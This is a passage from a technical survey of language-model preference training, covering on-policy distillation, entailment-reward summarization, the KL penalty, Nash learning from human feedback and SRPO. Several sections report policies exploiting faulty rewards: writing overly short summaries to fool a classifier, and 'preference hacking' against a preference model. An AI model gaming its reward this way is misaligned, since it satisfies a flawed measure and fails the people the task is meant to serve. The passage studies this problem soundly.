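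These results fit the theory well, since ShiQ's lead appears on tasks with intermediate rewards. The evidence is still thin because it comes from few benchmarks and only offline data. Like CoPG, ShiQ assumes a reliable reward.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the standard version, the student learns from a fixed set of texts produced by people or the teacher. When the student is used, however, it continues text it has generated itself, and an early mistake can lead to situations that never appeared in training.

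*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which makes the training on-policy. The student writes a response, and at each position the teacher computes probabilities for the next token given what the student has written so far. The update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas a reward model gives one score at the end.

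Developers can choose which divergence to minimize. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. A small student then has to spread its probability widely, including onto tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), lets the student concentrate on a few of the teacher's high-probability outputs, which often improves quality but reduces variety. The generalized Jensen-Shannon family lies between the two. No divergence was best on every task. Reverse KL worked best for following general instructions, while forward KL did well on arithmetic.

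The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. When trained on only 5% of the news articles and no reference summaries, on-policy GKD still beat standard distillation trained on the full dataset. These models are weak by today's standards (the teacher solved 27.9% of a set of grade-school math problems), so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

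GKD also combines easily with reinforcement learning. The objective becomes a weighted reward minus a weighted divergence from the teacher, so the teacher replaces μ. The penalty pulls the student toward a better model instead of holding it near its starting point. In a summarization test, this raised factual consistency above the teacher's level and brought the summaries closer to human-written ones.

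By 2026, researchers were studying on-policy distillation itself. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) studies where it helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines its failures. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) is about self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

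### Rewarding factual consistency

Rewards can also come from sources other than human comparisons. Summarization models often add details that the article doesn't support. To discourage this, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an existing classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. In their paper, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, the reward was the log-probability that the summary follows from the article, and a KL penalty kept the policy near the original summarizer.

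The team trained on BBC news articles with two settings, equivalent to τ of about 0.11 and 0.25. Three people then rated each of 100 summaries per model. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

| Model | Faithful, by classifier | Faithful, by people | Covers the main point | Concise | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
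| τ ≈ 0.25 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| τ ≈ 0.11 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

People's ratings rose on all three counts, so the gain is real. But the classifier, which also supplied the reward, accepted far more summaries than people did. Some of the remaining errors were facts the model had learned elsewhere. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. Part of the gain also came from leaving out details, such as a time or place, which happened in 27 of 60 revisions that changed the classifier's verdict.

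In related work on music, Cideron and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a music generator on automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the text prompt in *MusicRL*. Listeners preferred the result to the original generator 83% of the time, and preferred a version trained on users' preferences to the original 74% of the time. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward from example texts instead of only copying them token by token. This matched or improved task performance and made the output more varied.

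### Does the KL penalty work?

The penalty is supposed to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. How well it does so depends on τ and the size of the errors. Suppose μ produces a nonsense response 1% of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points relative to everything else. By the formula for π\*, the optimal policy produces nonsense 11% of the time when τ is 2, 60% when τ is 1, and 99.6% when τ is 0.5. The penalty for always giving a response that μ gives 1% of the time is only τ ln 100, or about 4.6τ, so a large enough error outweighs it.

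*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves, in the general case, that the true reward lost by training on a faulty reward model grows with the model's error and with 1/τ. It also shows that averaging several reward models reduces this loss, though averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

Their main result follows from the equality at the start of this section. Average it over π\*, then over μ, and subtract. The constant cancels, leaving

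E_π\*[r] − E_μ[r] = τ [KL(π\*‖μ) + KL(μ‖π\*)].

In the two-response example, the right side is 0.5 × (0.328 + 0.434) = 0.381, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.881. This is the most reward that any method can gain for that amount of divergence from μ, and researchers can estimate it from samples of the original model before any training. On a safety task and a summarization task, PPO and GRPO, two common policy gradient methods, gained much less reward than the limit allows for their divergence from μ. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the limit, but this takes more computation for every answer.

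The summarization experiments give mixed evidence about how strong the penalty should be. People preferred the summaries from the 11-billion-parameter model trained with the weaker penalty, but that version also sampled text more randomly, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Even under the stronger penalty, a 220-million-parameter model exploited the classifier by writing summaries about half as long as the reference ones. In the CoPG experiments, the reward itself collapsed when τ was too low, and the validation loss did not show this.

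Since 2025, some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Their rewards often come from checking a final answer or running tests, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. They also want the policy to move far from μ, because the original model may rarely produce long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, they don't need to run the reference model. Their methods usually still limit how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which is similar to mirror descent.

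Some arguments for the penalty still hold when answers can be checked exactly. *InfAlign* (2024) argues that the penalty also preserves the abilities a model had before reinforcement learning, and proves this for a simple class of models. A math checker cannot detect that a model has become worse at conversation. Tests can also have loopholes. The offline methods above also need the penalty, because if τ is zero, the equality reduces to r(y) = c, which no policy can satisfy when the rewards differ.

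Developers therefore have the most reason to use a fixed penalty when the reward is learned or covers only part of what they want, and the least when the reward is an exact check and the original model seldom finds the right answer.

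## Can a language model be trained on preferences without a reward model?

A language model can be trained on preferences without a reward model in two ways. DPO and IPO train it directly on recorded comparisons, with no separate model of human judgment. Nash learning does use a separate model, but instead of scoring one response, this preference model takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) built a training method around it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which first appeared in December 2023. Geist is one of nine authors marked as equal contributors.

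### Training as a game

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to y′, and P(π ≻ π′) for the average of this probability when policy π writes y and policy π′ writes y′. The goal is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

π\* = the policy π that maximizes [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

This is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee winning more often than that. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use that policy, neither gains by switching, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

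As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps both players near the reference policy μ. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z.

This formula looks like the RLHF solution, with the response's win rate against π\* in place of its reward. Since π\* appears on both sides, the formula is a condition that π\* must satisfy and does not give the policy directly.

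### Why compare instead of score?

Munos and colleagues' first argument is that scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three people rank three responses 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3, from best to worst. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

Average scores and win rates can rank policies differently even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a policy must use the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average score possible is then 0.73, which comes from mixing only the first two responses. But a policy that always gives the third response beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty can act as a soft constraint of this kind.

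The second argument is that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the fitted scores depend on which responses people happened to compare, because the fit ranks each response by its average win rate against the others in the data. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), which Geist co-wrote, gives a small example. Response C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time. If the data contain all three equally often, C has the highest average. If 70% of the data are B, A has a higher average than C, at 81% against C's 71%, because it almost always beats B. The equilibrium without a penalty is C in both cases. A perfect preference model would not depend on the data either, though a real one is less accurate on kinds of responses it has rarely seen.

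### What happens when people disagree?

The third argument is that the equilibrium better reflects a divided population. In Munos and colleagues' example, three groups each care about one comparison and are indifferent about the rest. Group 1 always prefers response 2 to 1, group 2 prefers 1 to 3, and group 3 prefers 3 to 2. The group sizes depend on a number ε. At ε = 0.1, group 1 makes up 23.3% of people and the others 38.3% each. Response 2 then beats 1 with probability 61.7% (all of group 1 and half of everyone else), while 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2 with probability 69.2% each.

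If the data contain all three responses equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.10, −0.10 and 0. The policy that maximizes reward therefore always gives response 1, even though response 2 beats it 61.7% of the time. The equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. It changes smoothly with the group sizes, whereas the reward-maximizing policy switches abruptly from response 1 to response 2 when ε becomes negative.

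This comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which RLHF normally includes. With a uniform μ and τ = 1, the RLHF policy is (0.367, 0.301, 0.332), which is also mixed and changes smoothly. The two methods differ substantially when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.05, RLHF gives (0.867, 0.016, 0.117), while the penalized equilibrium is (0.411, 0.335, 0.254). The RLHF policy is mixed only because the penalty pulls it toward μ, and it gives almost no probability to the second response, the only one that beats the first.

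Voting theorists call the unpenalized equilibrium a maximal lottery, a rule that chooses among options at random with carefully set probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it for language models, partly because it always selects a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority, if one exists. But this property limits the argument about diversity. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If there are two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium includes the second only when the penalty is added, which is also true of RLHF.

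Small changes in preferences can also shift the equilibrium sharply. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each wins 51% to 49%. The equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. If one of those majorities grows to 53%, the third response's probability rises from 33% to 60%. If that majority instead falls just below 50%, one response beats both others, making it a Condorcet winner, and gets all the probability. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to small changes in the population for choices among AI models, and proposes optimizing for the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

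The argument for Nash learning is stronger if the aim is to satisfy people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that people have different utilities and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a limit on distance from μ, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially as people's choices become more decisive. It can even be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not sampled independently. Nash learning avoids both problems. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the difference is on ordinary data.

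The quality of the preference model also matters. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that pairwise models can give different answers when the two responses swap places, and that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. Ten responses require 45 comparisons, but only ten scores if each response is scored separately. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that several preference models in practical use, including Munos and colleagues', do not guarantee that the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside it.

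### Nash-MD, step by step

Fictitious play is a simple way to find an equilibrium, but each new policy responds to a mixture of all earlier ones, so developers would have to store and run many large language models. Nash-MD (MD for mirror descent) needs only the current policy πₜ and the reference policy μ. With learning rate η, each update has two steps.

1. Form an opponent by mixing the two policies geometrically: πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
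2. Shift the opponent's probabilities toward the responses that beat it: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ^μ)).

In the three-group example with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1, η = 1 and a current policy of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), the opponent is (0.76, 0.12, 0.12). Response 2 beats this opponent 57% of the time, response 1 51% and response 3 38%. The new policy is (0.77, 0.13, 0.10), so probability moves from response 1 mostly to response 2.

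Munos and colleagues proved that each update multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1−ητ and adds at most 2η². With η falling as 2/(τ(t+2)), this gives

KL(π\*‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1)).

The bound applies to the last policy, so there is no need to average over earlier ones. It is weak when τ is small. At τ = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, it guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 only after about 1.25 million updates.

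Online mirror descent also penalizes distance from the mixture, and differs from Nash-MD only in measuring win rates against the current policy. Its standard guarantee covers only the average of all policies, because the latest one can circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues note that in a version for the penalized game, the latest policy does converge, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability μ gives to any response, which is tiny for a language model. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on that probability.

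The version for neural networks, Nash-MD-PG, uses policy gradient. The current policy writes y, the opponent writes y′, and the update moves the parameters along

∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))].

Training makes y more likely if it wins by enough to outweigh the penalty. Sampling from the exact mixture over whole responses is infeasible, so the program mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. Munos and colleagues left studying the effect of this approximation for future work.

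The practical version also fixes the weight on μ at a constant β, whereas in the theorem the weight falls toward zero. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that where training settles, the mixture of the policy with μ is an equilibrium of a game with penalty τ/(1−β). At β = 0.125, that penalty is 14% stronger than the intended τ.

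A second variant, Nash-EMA-PG, trains the policy against an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. It has no comparable guarantee, because averaging a network's parameters does not average its behavior.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summarizing text. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out data, the preference model agreed with people 78% of the time and the reward model 76%. They trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps each. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pairing of policies. The table shows how often each Nash-MD-PG policy beat the RLHF policy, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

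| Weight on the initial model (β) | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the initial model) | 14.8% |

A small weight on the initial model did better than none, and a large weight did much worse. The policy with β = 1 trained only to beat the initial model, but it did so 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the RLHF policy. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy trained against one fixed opponent exploits the preference model's errors. Replacing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem of optimizing against an imperfect model of human judgment. Nash-EMA-PG at best roughly matched RLHF.

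The 59.8% result is weak evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF. It comes from the best of several settings, and the dip at β = 0.25 is larger than the margin of error, so chance differences between training runs probably matter. No humans rated the summaries. The two methods also used different learned models and different values of τ. Munos and colleagues say they were illustrating the method and did not aim to show it was superior.

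### Later methods

Calandriello and colleagues found a simpler way to reach the same equilibrium. In online IPO, the current policy writes both responses in each training pair and a preference model labels them. The average update points in the same direction as self-play in the penalized game. Online IPO's updates may be less noisy than Nash-MD-PG's because it learns from both responses at once, while Nash-MD-PG learns only from y.

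They compared the methods on summaries, again with PaLM 2 as judge, but tuned each method separately and trained it three times. Online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time, and Nash-MD-PG beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model 72.9% of the time. The 72.9% figure probably overstates the gap, because the team had selected settings and checkpoints for their win rate against that baseline. An online version of DPO, which does not generally seek the equilibrium, did about as well against the same baseline, winning 72.7% of the time. The advantage over reinforcement learning may therefore come from the preference model or the selection rather than the equilibrium.

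*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also use self-play to look for this equilibrium, called the "minimax winner" in the first paper and the "von Neumann winner" in the second.

More recent work concentrates on speed and stability. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step to counteract the tendency to circle the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' theorem covers a table of probabilities but not a policy defined by parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges under self-play with parametrized policies. It also finds a possible instability, which it addresses by adding a proximal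 term that keeps each round of training near a recent policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to image generators, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) is an empirical study of another variant, Direct Nash Optimization.

### SRPO and its use in a released model

Geist's own follow-up, with Choi and others at Cohere, needs neither a reward model nor a preference model. Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) trains a policy π that writes a response y, and a revision policy π† that sees y and writes an improved version y′. The objective is

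min over π, max over π† of: E[P(y′ ≻ y)] − τ KL(π†‖μ) + τ KL(π‖μ).

The revision policy learns to improve responses as much as possible, and π learns to write responses that leave little room for improvement. For a given y, the best revision policy is proportional to μ(y′|y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/τ). As in CoPG, comparing two responses cancels the unknown constant:

P(y′ ≻ y) = ½ + τ [ln(π†(y′|y)/μ(y′|y)) − ln(π†(y|y)/μ(y|y))].

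Choi and colleagues derive a similar equation that also contains π. Training minimizes the squared error in both equations on recorded comparisons. The same language model is used for both roles, depending on whether its prompt includes a draft. In theory, the solution does not depend on which responses the data contain. In the example with responses A, B and C, SRPO still chose C when most of the data were B, while DPO and IPO switched to A.

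The argument about diversity does not apply to SRPO. The revision policy receives the response before producing its own, so being unpredictable does not help π. In the three-group example with a very weak penalty, the objective favors response 1 alone, because the response that beats it most often does so only 61.7% of the time.

Choi and colleagues used SRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested it on news articles. After the model had revised its summaries five times, GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than it preferred DPO's. The gap was smaller on Reddit posts. In a second test, with an 8-billion-parameter model on the 500 difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, SRPO without revision beat DPO 53.7% of the time and IPO 51.1%. When each model revised its answers once, those figures rose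 to 67.5% and 57.5%, but further revisions made the answers worse. Most of the benefit thus comes from learning to revise, which requires generating at least two responses for every answer. Training on the revision equation alone nearly matched the best result, which supports this conclusion.

Cohere used SRPO to train a released model. According to *Command A*, SRPO performed best across evaluations among four methods for training on recorded preferences (the others were DPO, IPO and SLiC), and Cohere chose it for the initial instruction-following model. The comparison did not include Nash-MD, so it is evidence for a method related to Nash learning rather than for the original method. Cohere used SRPO again in the final stage of training, alternating it with ordinary RLHF, but still used a Bradley-Terry reward model to pick the better and worse responses for SRPO to learn from.
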